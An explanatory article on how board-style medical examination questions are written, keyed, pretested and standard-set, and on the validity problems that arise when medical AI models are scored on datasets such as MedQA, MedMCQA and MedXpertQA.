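# Board-style examination questions as tests of medical AI: how they are built, keyed and validated

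## What board examination questions are and how AI models are tested on them

A board examination is a standardised test that doctors take to get a licence to practise or a specialty certificate. Most rely heavily on multiple-choice questions. Researchers now give similar questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and treat the percentage of correct answers as a measure of the models' medical knowledge.

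Researchers commonly test medical AI models on examination questions. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers tested models on public question sets built from medical examinations, and in the other 40% they used data from real hospitals. The most popular set was MedQA, which consists of questions from the US licensing examination. The count comes from a position paper critical of how the field uses such tests. Older papers have also had more time to gather citations, so the count reflects the influential papers of the early 2020s better than it reflects current research.

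### The examinations

In the United States a new doctor needs a licence from a state medical board, and the boards rely on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) describes the format of its three parts, called Steps. Step 1 has about 280 multiple-choice questions on the basic sciences. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge has about 316, on what a doctor needs to know to treat patients under supervision. Step 3 covers unsupervised practice and takes two days, with about 412 questions and 13 or 14 computer-simulated cases. Candidates typically must get around 60% of the questions right to pass.

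Specialty certification comes later. Radiology residents, doctors in specialist training, take the American Board of Radiology's Qualifying (Core) Exam, a computer-based test that covers every branch of the specialty and its physics. Candidates pass or fail it as a whole. Between 2016 and 2025, 84% to 95% of residents passed at the first attempt, according to the board's *Scoring and Results*. The board also holds oral exams, which *An Explanation of ABR Oral Exam Scoring* (Wagner, Newell and colleagues, 2026) describes as one-on-one video sessions between a candidate and an expert examiner. Multiple-choice tests of AI models don't cover the oral exams.

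Three other examinations appear often in research on radiology and AI. The American College of Radiology runs a yearly in-training examination (DXIT) that shows residents their progress but does not certify them, so a model cannot officially pass it, and its score can only be compared with those of residents at a given stage. British radiologists sit the examinations for Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR), which start with physics and anatomy, go on to single-best-answer questions and finish with image reporting and an oral examination. The Japan Radiological Society's specialist examination is in Japanese, and many of its questions depend on images.

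### The parts of a question

Examiners call a question together with its answer options an item. Here is one made up for illustration:

> A 54-year-old woman with no history of cancer has a CT scan without contrast medium. It shows a smooth, homogeneous 2-cm nodule in the left adrenal gland, with a mean attenuation of 4 Hounsfield units. What is the most likely diagnosis?
>
> A. Adrenal metastasis
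> B. Pheochromocytoma
> C. Lipid-rich adenoma
> D. Adrenocortical carcinoma

Everything down to the question mark is the stem. The four diagnoses are the options. C is the key, the answer counted as correct, and A, B and D are distractors, wrong answers that an unprepared candidate might find attractive. The attenuation determines the answer. On the Hounsfield scale, which CT scanners use for density, water is 0 and fat is about −100. A homogeneous adrenal nodule at 10 units or below usually contains enough fat for radiologists to call it a benign adenoma, while the other three masses usually measure higher.

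The format follows the American Board of Radiology's *Item Writers' Guide* (2018). Background comes before the question, the item tests one concept, and a candidate who knows the subject should be able to answer with the options covered. The board's more recent *Item Writing Presentation DR OLA* (2025) recommends four options, or three if there is no plausible fourth. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which co-sponsors the USMLE, applies the same rule about covering the options. Its item-writing guide (NBME (2021)) gives an example that fails because nobody could begin to answer it without reading the options: "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?", followed by five unrelated statements about heredity, pain, imaging, sex and treatment.

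The wrong answers offered, called distractors, do much to determine how hard a multiple-choice item is, so the percentage correct always depends on them. The radiology board's guide illustrates this with a question about the capital of Arizona. A candidate with very little knowledge can pick Phoenix over Albuquerque, Dallas and Sacramento, but has to know Arizona to pick it over Tucson, Flagstaff and Yuma. Similarly, the adrenal item would test almost nothing if its distractors were a kidney stone, a liver cyst and a broken rib.

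Distractors also don't have to be entirely false. NBME asks only that experts could rank all the options on a single scale from least to most likely and agree on the top one. A metastasis can occasionally measure 4 units, for example, but it is a much less likely diagnosis in this patient. The key therefore records the experts' judgement, and a model that gives a different answer has sometimes chosen an option they consider less likely rather than false.

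Badly written options can also give the answer away. NBME lists flaws such as a key that is longer than the distractors or a word that appears in both stem and key. One of its examples is a question about where local anaesthetics act and in what chemical form. The five options combine three forms of the drug (anionic, cationic, uncharged) with two places (inside or outside the nerve membrane). "Inside" appears three times, "anionic" only once, and three of the five options involve a charge, so a candidate who knows no pharmacology can arrive at "cationic, inside" by counting. Item writers create this flaw when they write the key first and then vary it to make the distractors. A program trained on text could use the same shortcut, and its score would then partly reflect how the options were written.

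### How examining bodies vet an item

Before anyone writes a question, a committee draws up a blueprint that sets how many items each topic gets. NBME's example for a cardiovascular test allots ten items to ischaemic heart disease, six to hypertension, four to systolic heart failure and two to diastolic heart failure. *The Life Cycle of an ABR Exam Question* (Podgorsak, Covey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the radiology board's blueprint avoids trivia and facts that a doctor would normally look up on the web. The board produces about 5,000 new items a year to fill its blueprints.

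Suppose a volunteer radiologist submits the adrenal question for a board examination, along with its key, its distractors and a published reference that supports the key. Editors revise the wording, and staff check any images for quality and for details that could identify the patient. A committee of specialists then reviews the question online and debates it by video, looking mainly for ambiguity. The question is reviewed again when the committees assemble the whole examination.

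The USMLE also tries out new items on real candidates before scoring them, as *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009) describes. Each committee member writes about 50 items a year and reads them aloud at a three-day meeting, where colleagues accept, rewrite or delete them. They typically accept 90% or more. Each accepted item then appears unscored in a live examination, and candidates do not know which items count. At least 200 people answer it before anyone decides whether to use it for scoring. NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) describes the same sequence today: committee review, pretesting, scored use, periodic re-review and retirement.

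Pretesting yields two statistics. Facility is the share of candidates who answer correctly, and NBME calls it the p-value (it has nothing to do with the p-value of significance tests). Discrimination measures how well the item separates strong candidates from weak ones, usually as the correlation between getting this item right and the score on the whole test. One common version is the point-biserial correlation,

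$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the facility, $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average total scores of those who got the item right and wrong, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all total scores. If 150 of 200 candidates answer the adrenal item correctly, and they average 72% on the whole test against 64% for the rest, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the facility is 0.75 and the discrimination about 0.35. That would clear the USMLE's general limits as of 2009, which were a facility between 30% and 97% and a positive discrimination.

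These numbers catch mistakes that committees miss. NBME shows the results for an item with B as its official key, comparing the top and bottom quarters of candidates by total score:

| Candidates choosing each option (%) | A | B (key) | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 1 | 1 | 91 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom quarter | 20 | 6 | 51 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 9 | 2 | 76 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

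Only 2% of candidates chose the official answer, and they did worse than others on the rest of the test (discrimination −0.21). The correct answer is almost certainly C. Once a content expert confirms this and changes the key, the facility becomes 76% and the item works well. In another of NBME's examples, 43% of candidates chose a distractor and 31% chose the key, with a discrimination of −0.09. This pattern is typical of an item with two defensible answers.

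The radiology board runs a similar analysis after each examination, before candidates get their results. It looks for faults such as two reasonably correct answers, according to Podgorsak and colleagues. According to the American Board of Radiology's *Exam Scoring and Results*, statisticians flag suspect items, specialists review them, and the board recalculates everyone's score if it drops an item. A research team that writes its own board-style questions for a model seldom has hundreds of candidates to try them on. Without those candidates, a wrong key like the one in the table can go unnoticed and count against every model that gives the right answer.

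### Where the pass mark comes from

The USMLE and the radiology board each set a fixed standard and pass everyone who meets it, rather than deciding in advance what share of candidates should fail. Examiners commonly set such a standard with the Angoff method, in which a panel reviews the questions one at a time. In the usual wording, given in the College of Kinesiologists of Ontario's *How the Exam Is Marked and Receiving Results*, each judge estimates what percentage of minimally competent applicants will answer the question correctly. Cooke, who served on the radiology board's panel, recalls in *Volunteer Gets Hands-On Knowledge of Angoff Process* that it was harder to judge whether a minimally competent radiologist *would* answer correctly than whether they *should*.

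A small example with three judges and five items shows the arithmetic:

| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 55% | 65% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% | 70% | 75% |

The averages add up to 340%, so the panel expects a borderline candidate to get 3.4 of the five items right, which gives a raw pass mark of 68%. Harder questions would lower the estimates and therefore the pass mark.

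In practice, the panel's figure is a starting point. USMLE panels first rate old questions, then see how real candidates did on them, adjust their idea of the borderline candidate, and rate a new set. A committee considers the result alongside surveys of medical schools and licensing boards, trends in candidates' performance and the precision of the scores. After such a review in June 2025, the programme raised the Step 2 pass mark from 214 to 218 on its three-digit scale (USMLE, *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025*, 2025).

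The claim that a model "passed" is weaker than it sounds. An Angoff pass mark applies only to the questions the judges rated, so researchers who compare a model's score on one set of questions with the pass mark for another are assuming that the two sets are equally hard. The judges also set the mark by guessing which questions a borderline radiologist would miss. They have trained such people and know roughly what else they can do, but nobody has comparable experience with borderline language models.

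### Giving the item to a model

A researcher tests a model on the adrenal question by sending it a prompt. The prompt is usually a short instruction, such as "Reply with the letter of the best option", followed by the stem and the four options. Some researchers ask for the letter alone, and others let the model write out its reasoning first. A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, could also receive the scan. In the text version, the item writer has already found and measured the nodule, which a radiologist would do in a hospital.

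Researchers must convert the model's written reply into a letter before they can score it. This is easy if the reply is just "C". If it is a paragraph that ends by recommending C, a short program can search for a phrase like "the answer is", or a person can read the reply. Other replies are harder to score because they may contain two options, the right diagnosis without a letter, or a refusal to answer. Whether researchers count these as wrong, leave them out or ask again can change the score, particularly for models that do not follow formatting instructions.

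A reply that matches the key scores 1 and any other reply scores 0, and accuracy is the total divided by the number of items. Blind guessing on four-option items gets 25% on average, and scores on short tests vary a good deal by chance. The Radiological Society of North America's *ChatGPT Passes Radiology Board Exam* reported that in an early radiology study from 2023, ChatGPT answered 104 of 150 board-style questions correctly, or 69%, against a Canadian pass grade of 70%. The 95% margin of error on that score is about seven percentage points either way, so the study could not establish whether the model's true accuracy was above or below the pass grade.

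### Three kinds of validity

An accuracy of 69% or 95% describes how a model did on a particular set of questions. Whether it supports a conclusion about medical ability is a question of validity. Psychologists have studied validity for decades because they too measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. Alaa and colleagues apply the traditional division of validity into three types to medical language models.

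*Criterion validity* is the extent to which test scores correlate with an outside measure of the same ability. For a test of diagnostic reasoning, the natural outside measure is accuracy on real patients. Researchers could match each examination question with hospital cases that require the same knowledge, then check whether models that answer the question correctly also diagnose the cases correctly. The validity is predictive if the outside measure is taken after the test, and concurrent if both are taken at about the same time.

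*Content validity* is how well a test's items represent the range of work the test is meant to cover. Alaa and colleagues illustrate it with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire. A 1982 review compared the inventory with the nine official criteria for depression at the time and found that it covered six well and two partly, and missed agitation altogether. Examining bodies use blueprints to prevent such gaps. A researcher who keeps only some of an examination's questions, such as those without images, loses part of that protection.

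*Construct validity* is the extent to which differences in test scores come from differences in the ability the test is said to measure. If an examination measures diagnostic reasoning, models that reason better about real patients should rank higher on it. The ranking should also agree with rankings from other tests of diagnosis, but need not agree with those from tests of other abilities, such as summarising documents.

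Later theorists, above all Samuel Messick, treated the first two kinds as part of the third. In this modern view, all evidence about validity concerns how people interpret and use the scores, so a test is never valid in itself. The same USMLE questions may be a sound basis for licensing doctors but a poor one for choosing software.

### From a marked answer to a claim about practice

The psychometrician Michael Kane, whom Alaa and colleagues credit with extending this view, gave it a practical form. In his account, anyone who draws a conclusion from a test score makes a series of four inferences (scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and use), and each rests on assumptions that can be checked.

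Scoring a model's reply assumes that the key is correct, that the program picked out the letter the model meant, and that the researcher treated every model alike. If the adrenal item had been miskeyed as A, a model that correctly answered C would have lost a mark.

Generalisation is the inference from a model's score on these items to the score it would get on all the items that could have been in the test. NBME advises examiners to use 100 or more questions, spread broadly over the subject, if they want a score that would be similar on another occasion. Generalising a model's score also assumes that the sampled questions are as new to the model as the unsampled ones. If the training data contained the adrenal item and its answer, a correct reply is weak evidence that the model would answer another adrenal item correctly.

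The rules for writing examination questions make them less like clinical work, which limits extrapolation from one to the other. The radiology board tells its writers to include only the information needed to answer. Its guide shortens the history of a woman with colon cancer by removing mentions of her bleeding, lymph node results and weight loss, because the question does not depend on them. NBME warns against following real patients too closely, since they often have atypical features that could confuse a candidate. Both rules make examinations fairer, but they also remove much of what makes practice difficult, including deciding which facts matter and noticing when a case does not fit. The radiologist who sees the adrenal nodule in a hospital has hundreds of images, perhaps a one-line referral, and no list of four diagnoses with exactly one correct answer.

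Studies that compare doctors' licensing scores with their later professional performance give some independent support for inferring one from the other. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the examinations serve the same purpose for language models, though they expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to compare new models. The link between a model's score and its performance in practice therefore needs evidence from studies of models themselves.

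Use is the step from expected performance to a decision, such as licensing a doctor or letting a model draft radiology reports. Accuracy alone cannot justify the decision, which also depends on how harmful the errors are, who would catch them and what the alternative is. Licensing authorities never rely on a doctor's score alone. To take Step 3 of the USMLE, a candidate must have a medical degree and have passed the first two Steps, and the USMLE program recommends that the candidate has also completed, or nearly completed, at least a year of postgraduate training. By then, teachers and supervisors have watched the candidate deal with patients for years. A model that answers the same questions has no such history, so a hospital that relied on its score would be using the score in place of the evidence that years of supervised training provide about doctors.

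## How question sets are assembled and which questions are left out

Researchers get their questions in four main ways. They use official papers from an examining body, write board-style questions themselves, take practice questions from the banks that candidates revise with, or download a dataset that somebody else collected from the web. Each source has a different weakness:

| Source | Fidelity to the real examination | Secrecy | Reproducibility |
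|---|---|---|---|
| Official papers | High for a complete paper | Low once the examiners publish them | Good for public papers, otherwise depends on permission |
| Questions by the researchers | Depends on the writers | High at first | Poor unless the researchers share the questions |
| Question banks | Imitation of the real style | Partial | Needs access to the bank and a list of the questions |
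| Web datasets | Often a mixture of real and practice questions | None | High, since everyone can download the same file |

In an official examination, the examiners have already chosen the topics and difficulty, and real candidates have sat it. *Performance of ChatGPT on questions from the Brazilian College of Radiology* used 165 questions from the college's yearly tests for residents. The college posts them on its website, so the study is easy to repeat, but the questions may have been in a model's training data. For *Response accuracy of GPT-4 across languages*, researchers obtained 146 questions from the Japanese specialist examination with the radiology society's permission. The society does not disclose the answers, so two radiologists worked out a key.

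Researchers who write their own questions avoid the risk that a model has already seen them. Bakhsh and Ageely (2026), in *Enhancing medical education with AI*, tested seven models on 120 questions at the level of fourth-year medical students. They used new questions to keep their faculty's real examinations secure. Two radiology lecturers trained in question writing composed them from the course materials. The questions were not tried on students, so their facility and discrimination are unknown.

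In *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams*, Wei (2025) took 150 questions from two revision websites, BoardVitals and CanadaQBank, and kept only those that two radiologists both considered suitable. Wei describes the questions as coming from past board examinations, but also says that he chose the websites because their questions closely reflect the real ones. It is safer to treat the questions as similar to real exam questions than as taken from past exams.

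### The 150 questions that ChatGPT "passed"

For a 2023 study in which ChatGPT scored 69%, Toronto radiologist Rajesh Bhayana and two colleagues assembled 150 multiple-choice questions modelled on the radiology examinations of Canada's Royal College and the American Board of Radiology. The questions were meant to be as hard as the real ones and to resemble them in style and content. None had images. Neither RSNA's announcement nor the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Triumph*, identifies who wrote and checked the questions or mentions testing them on residents. Without such testing, the match in difficulty is a matter of judgement.

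The researchers sorted the questions by the kind of thinking they required. Lower-order questions need recall or basic understanding, while higher-order questions ask the candidate to apply, analyse or combine information. These terms come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use widely. The researchers then divided the higher-order questions into five types. The results for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, were:

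| Type of question | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-order | 61 | 51 (84%) |
| Higher-order: description of imaging findings | 46 | 28 (61%) |
| Higher-order: clinical management | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| Higher-order: application of concepts | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Higher-order: calculation and classification | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Higher-order: disease associations | 7 | 4 (57%) |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the other types from the total.)

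One lower-order question was about dislocations of the wrist bones. One calculation question gave the density of an adrenal nodule before an injection of contrast medium (27 Hounsfield units), soon after it (88) and some minutes later (45), and asked what percentage of the added density had washed out. The answer is (88 − 45)/(88 − 27), or 70%, but ChatGPT used a wrong formula. A question about imaging findings described the classic appearance of a septate uterus, a womb with a dividing wall, and asked for the diagnosis. It is higher-order because the candidate has to interpret the description, though not an image.

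The mix of these question types affected whether ChatGPT "passed", which it narrowly failed to do. If the set had contained 89 lower-order and 61 higher-order questions, instead of the reverse, the same success rates would have given a passing score of about 74%. Leaving out the 15 physics questions, of which the model got six right, would also have produced a pass, because it scored 73% on the other 135.

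These questions had no official pass mark, so the researchers used the Royal College's 70%. Wei explains that Canadian candidates must reach this mark on all written components of the examination. Wei also used 70%, because the American board's standard was difficult to ascertain. GPT-4, the successor model, answered 121 of Bhayana's questions correctly, or 81%, which is above 70% even after allowing for chance. Whether that counts as a pass still depends on whether the Royal College's mark suits these questions.

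*Evaluation of Reliability, Repeatability, Robustness, and Confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* (2024) reused the same 150 questions, testing both models on them repeatedly. Reusing a set makes results easier to compare, but any faults in the questions affect every study that uses them.

### What MedQA, MedMCQA and Medbullets contain

Papers commonly present MedQA as a collection of questions from the US licensing examination. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives MedQA's source as the NBME. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset, encourages this reading by saying in its abstract that the questions were collected from medical board exams. It later says that the dataset mixes real examinations with mock tests, and its appendix lists the websites used. For the US questions,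 these are Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three companies that provide practice questions for medical students.

MedQA's US questions are therefore best described as USMLE-style practice questions. Some may have appeared in real examinations, but the published sources don't show which. Practice questions need not have gone through anything like the USMLE's pretesting. Only the Taiwanese part of the dataset came directly from an official examination website.

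The US part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. To stay within copyright law, Jin and colleagues also shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four. The deletion makes guessing easier and sometimes removes the most tempting wrong option. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 scored 74.2% on the test set with five options and 78.6% with four.

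MedMCQA is larger and comes from India. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, describe it as more than 194,000 questions from AIIMS PG and NEET PG, two entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training. Their own breakdown looks rather different:

| Part of MedMCQA | Source | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Mock tests and online test series | 182,822 |
| Development | NEET PG, from 2001 | 4,183 |
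| Test | AIIMS PG, from 1991 | 6,150 |

About 95% of the questions thus come from mock tests. *Medmarks* (2026), a recent collection of medical benchmarks, mentions both kinds of source but not the proportions. The high share of mock questions matters less for scoring models than it might seem, because Pal and colleagues kept the real examination questions for the development and test parts. They also removed from those parts questions that were nearly identical to others in the dataset. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, divided MedQA at random, so its training and test parts contain questions from the same websites. The answers to MedMCQA's test part are not public, as Griot and colleagues note, so researchers who want to mark a model themselves have to use the 4,183 development questions.

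These questions are also much shorter than MedQA's, averaging about 13 words compared with 117 (the two teams counted slightly differently). Most ask for a fact and have no patient vignette. A model's scores on the two datasets therefore reflect different kinds of question as well as different countries.

Medbullets is both a study website and a dataset taken from it. Chen and colleagues collected 308 questions in the style of USMLE Steps 2 and 3 from links that Medbullets posted on X between April 2022 and December 2023, and left out the images. GPT-4 scored 66.2% on the four-option version, 12 points below its MedQA score. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer questions being harder. They ruled out the explanation that MedQA is easier because it includes Step 1 questions, since GPT-4 did about equally well on MedQA's Step 1 and Step 2/3 questions. No question appears in both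 datasets, but they are not fully independent because the Medbullets website is also one of MedQA's sources.

Even the size of a public dataset can vary between papers. *MedPAIR* (2025), which compares what doctors and models treat as relevant in a question, lists 298 questions in Medbullets rather than 308. Ten questions could change a score by at most about three percentage points, but researchers need to know which ones are missing to reproduce a result exactly.

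### Questions that disappear before the test

Researchers rarely use every question they collect. They most often drop those with images, as in the Brazilian and Japanese studies above, Wei's study, MedMCQA and Medbullets. In 2023 they often had little choice, because ChatGPT could not yet read images. *Generative pre-trained transformer 4o (GPT-4o) in solving text-based multiple response questions* drew 52 questions from the 2023 sessions of the European Diploma in Radiology, all text-based and lower-order. A score on those 52 measures a model's recall of radiological facts and hardly anything else the diploma tests.

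Other questions are lost for technical reasons. Official papers are usually PDF files, and a program has to separate each question from its options, tables and pictures. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this in *KokushiMD-10* for over 11,500 questions from ten Japanese healthcare licensing examinations held from 2020 to 2024. They turned the pages into images and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet copy each question into a standard form. They then used scripts to look for missing and duplicate questions, and people checked a sample. The team also had to restore details such as underlining and chemical symbols. No model can reliably answer a question about an underlined phrase if the underlining is missing.

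Questions that fail to extract are unlikely to be a random sample, because most failures come from complicated layouts. Suppose a program loses 20 of the 200 questions in an exam, mostly ones with tables. A model answers 90% of the remaining 180 correctly but would have answered only half of the lost ones correctly. Its reported score is 90%, but it would have scored 86% on the full exam. If the researchers count the lost questions as wrong answers, the score drops to 81%. Each figure is correct for its own way of counting, so researchers have to report how many questions were lost and how they counted them.

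Dropping invalid questions is easier to defend. Liu and colleagues excluded a small number of blank or invalid questions because the real examinations also exclude them. This is fair to all models as long as the exclusions do not depend on their answers. Removing questions that the researchers' own experts disagree about is riskier, because these are often the difficult ones, and the remaining set is then easier than the original.

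Because they had whole official papers, Liu and colleagues could also use the official pass marks, which Bhayana's team could not. To pass the Japanese medical examination, a candidate must score at least 80% on a group of essential questions, achieve a sufficient overall score, and avoid "forbidden options", dangerous choices that result in automatic failure. Of 33 models that received only text, 12 passed at least one of the 50 papers, as did six of the 11 that also received images. About a fifth of the questions have images, though, so the text-only models did not take quite the same examination that the pass marks were set for.

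### The mix of topics and images

The choice of topics can raise or lower a score even when every question is sound. In *Performance evaluation of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Bard on the official board examination*, 23 of the 103 Japanese questions were about radiation oncology. Bhayana's team had only two topic groups, clinical radiology and physics. Higher-order questions made up 43% of the Japanese set, 59% of Bhayana's and 69% of Wei's. Some of that difference may come from how people sorted the questions, since no fixed rule separates understanding a fact from applying it.

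Filters can unintentionally change which topics a question set covers. Pal and colleagues wanted questions that a model could answer from the text alone, so they removed those containing words such as "graph", "map", "equation" and "India". "Graph" and "map" usually refer to a missing picture. But the questions came from an Indian examination, so excluding those that contained "India" probably also removed questions about the country's diseases and health programmes, which its doctors need to know about.

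In radiology the share of image questions matters most, because models have often done much worse on them. Bakhsh and Ageely's seven models averaged 95.2% on text questions and 64.5% on image questions. If a model's accuracy is $T$ on text questions and $I$ on image questions, and a fraction $q$ of the set has images, its overall score is

$$S = T - q\,(T - I)$$

Imagine model A, which gets 95% of text questions and 65% of image questions right, and model B, which gets 85% and 80%. Three research teams each give them 200 questions of the same difficulty and differ only in how many have images:

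| Set of 200 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No images | 190 (95%) | 170 (85%) |
| 20 with images | 184 (92%) | 169 (84.5%) |
| 140 with images | 148 (74%) | 163 (81.5%) |

Model A's score falls by 18 points between the second and third sets, although its abilities are the same, and the ranking reverses. A hospital that wanted help with reading scans would choose the wrong model if it relied on either of the first two sets. Separate scores for text and image questions would prevent this mistake, because anyone could then recalculate the total for a different mix.

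### Keeping the questions that models fail

By late 2024 the best models were scoring close to the maximum on the older datasets, with OpenAI's o1-preview reaching 96% on MedQA. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) designed *MedXpertQA* to be a harder test. They gathered 37,543 questions from public sources, covering two US licensing examinations, 17 American specialty boards, the American College of Radiology's in-training examination and the European Diploma, among others. They kept 4,460 (12%), of which 2,005 have images.

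Most of the cuts were for difficulty. The researchers had records of how people had answered the original questions, often 500 or more responses each, and used them to calculate a Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of options, $\hat{y}_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the key and 0 for the others. A high score means a hard question. Unlike facility, the score also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If 40% of people choose the key and 20% choose each of three distractors, $B$ is 0.12. If 40% choose the key and the other 60% all choose the same distractor, $B$ is 0.18. The researchers set the cut-off using experts' difficulty ratings. After this step, 10,146 questions remained, including some that had no human data and were not filtered this way.

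A wrong key also makes a question look hard. The miskeyed NBME question from the previous section has a Brier score of 0.26 with the wrong key and 0.01 with the right one. A difficulty filter would keep the faulty version and discard the corrected one, so a filtered set can easily contain a larger share of wrong keys than the original. Zuo and colleagues had licensed doctors review the questions after filtering, which should catch some wrong keys. Their list of errors found has categories for formatting, inconsistent information and unsuitable options, but none for wrong keys.

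Next, the researchers used AI models to filter the questions. Three small models each attempted every question four times, and two stronger ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each attempted it once. The researchers removed any question that a small model got right all four times and kept those that every model got wrong. That left 4,737 questions. Removing near-duplicates cut the number to 4,683, and the doctors' review cut it to 4,460.

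Selecting on failure is a reasonable way to make a test hard, but it is unfair to the models that did the selecting. Suppose two models, C and D, are equally good, and each gets 800 of 1,000 questions right:

| | D right | D wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **C right** | 680 | 120 |
| **C wrong** | 120 | 80 |

If the test keeps only the 200 questions that C got wrong, C scores 0% on this "hard" set and D scores 60%. C may get a few right by luck on a second try, but it will still look far worse than D. Models that share C's training data or design will probably repeat some of its mistakes and lose marks too. A newer model with different weaknesses will seem to be a large improvement.

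In MedXpertQA, the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both filtered the questions and took the finished test, scoring 21.3% on the text part. GPT-4o scored 30.4%, but Zuo and colleagues filtered with its August 2024 version and tested its November version. DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in the filtering, scored 37.8%. DeepSeek-R1 may well be the best of the three at medicine, but the size of its lead depends partly on which models filtered the questions. A fairer method is to filter with one group of models and compare only models outside that group, though similarities between related models would still cause some bias.

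The researchers also had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rephrase each question, so that models could not simply recall it from the web. For the text questions, the two models also replaced weak distractors and added new ones until there were ten options. Image questions have five, because many of their options depend on the picture. Blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time with ten options, compared with 25% with four, but the extra options also create more opportunities for error. The reviewing doctors found unsuitable options in 399 of the 2,578 text questions, about 15%, and corrected most of the faulty questions rather than deleting them. To limit leaks, Zuo and colleagues do not disclose where individual questions came from, so outsiders cannot compare the rewritten versions with the originals.

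Comparisons with people are affected too. Zuo and colleagues report that candidates preparing for licensing examinations scored 42.6% on the text part, slightly below o1's 44.7%. But the candidates answered the original questions, before they were rewritten and given extra options. The researchers argue that these changes would make little difference to people, but they didn't test anyone on the new versions. The human score is also low partly because the researchers used the same responses to select questions that people found hard. To save money, they ran o1 on only a tenth of the questions, about 245, so chance alone could move its score by six points in either direction.

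## Where the answer keys come from and how often they are wrong

Any mistake in an answer key becomes a mistake in the score. Keys differ in who chose the answers and in how anyone checked them:

| Kind of key | Who chose the answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official | The examining body | Often secret |
| Consensus | Specialists on the research team | A small panel can disagree or share a mistake |
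| Question bank | Authors working for a revision company | Outsiders rarely know how the company checks them |
| Dataset | Whoever wrote the original questions | Copying can add errors, and often nobody corrects them |
| Model-generated | A language model | The model's mistakes become the reference standard |

Official keys usually have the strongest checks, because examining bodies review items in committee and can correct a key when candidates' answers look odd. *KorMedMCQA* (2024), a dataset built from Korean licensing examinations, gives some evidence of how reliable such keys are. Its developers took 200 questions that at least two of three leading models had answered wrongly, and a doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist and a dentist each reviewed 50 to explain the errors. The reviewers blamed the key in 2% of cases, the question in another 4%, the models' lack of knowledge in 36% and faulty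 reasoning in 24%. They may have missed some bad keys, because only one person looked at each question and the task was to explain why the models had failed.

A dataset's key is usually copied from an existing one. MedQA's US questions, for example, use the answers given by the revision websites they came from. Copying can also make an existing error worse. If a website's answer was wrong, the correct option was among the four marked as incorrect. MedQA's creators deleted one of those four at random, so there was a one in four chance that they removed the correct option and left a question no model can answer correctly.

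Some developers now save labour by having a language model produce the key. MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark rather than an examination, asks models to calculate clinical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from a case description. For its key, GPT-4 extracted the facts and a program added them up. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the 1,047 test answers and flagged 26.6% as suspect. In a separate step, Gemini recalculated the answers without seeing the originals. Three physicians then worked through 50 cases in which the old and new answers differed widely, and agreed with the new answer in 37 and the old one in 10. Because those cases were chosen for disagreement, they do not give an overall error rate, but they suggest that many of the flags were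 justified.

### A consensus key for the Japanese radiology boards

Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, made their own answer key for the 2021, 2023 and 2024 Japanese specialist examinations because the radiology society does not publish the official answers. They left out the 2022 examination because they could not extract it from its PDF file. They kept only questions with images. At least three board-certified radiologists determined the answers, and the team dropped every question on which they were not unanimous, leaving 233 questions with 477 images. The three radiologists for the 2024 examination had 18, 23 and 30 years of experience.

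Each question had five options. In 210 questions one option was correct, and in the other 23 the candidate had to pick two. Blind guessing would therefore score about 19%. The researchers gave the questions to eight models in Japanese, once with the images and once without, and told them to choose an answer even if they were unsure. The percentages correct were:

| Model | With images | Without images |
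|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 67 |
| o4-mini | 70 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 59 |
| GPT-4.5 | 67 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61 | 55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42 | 44 |

The images made a statistically significant difference only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. The best model, o3, got two-thirds of the questions right without seeing the scans, so a high score on this set is weak evidence that a model can read scans. These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

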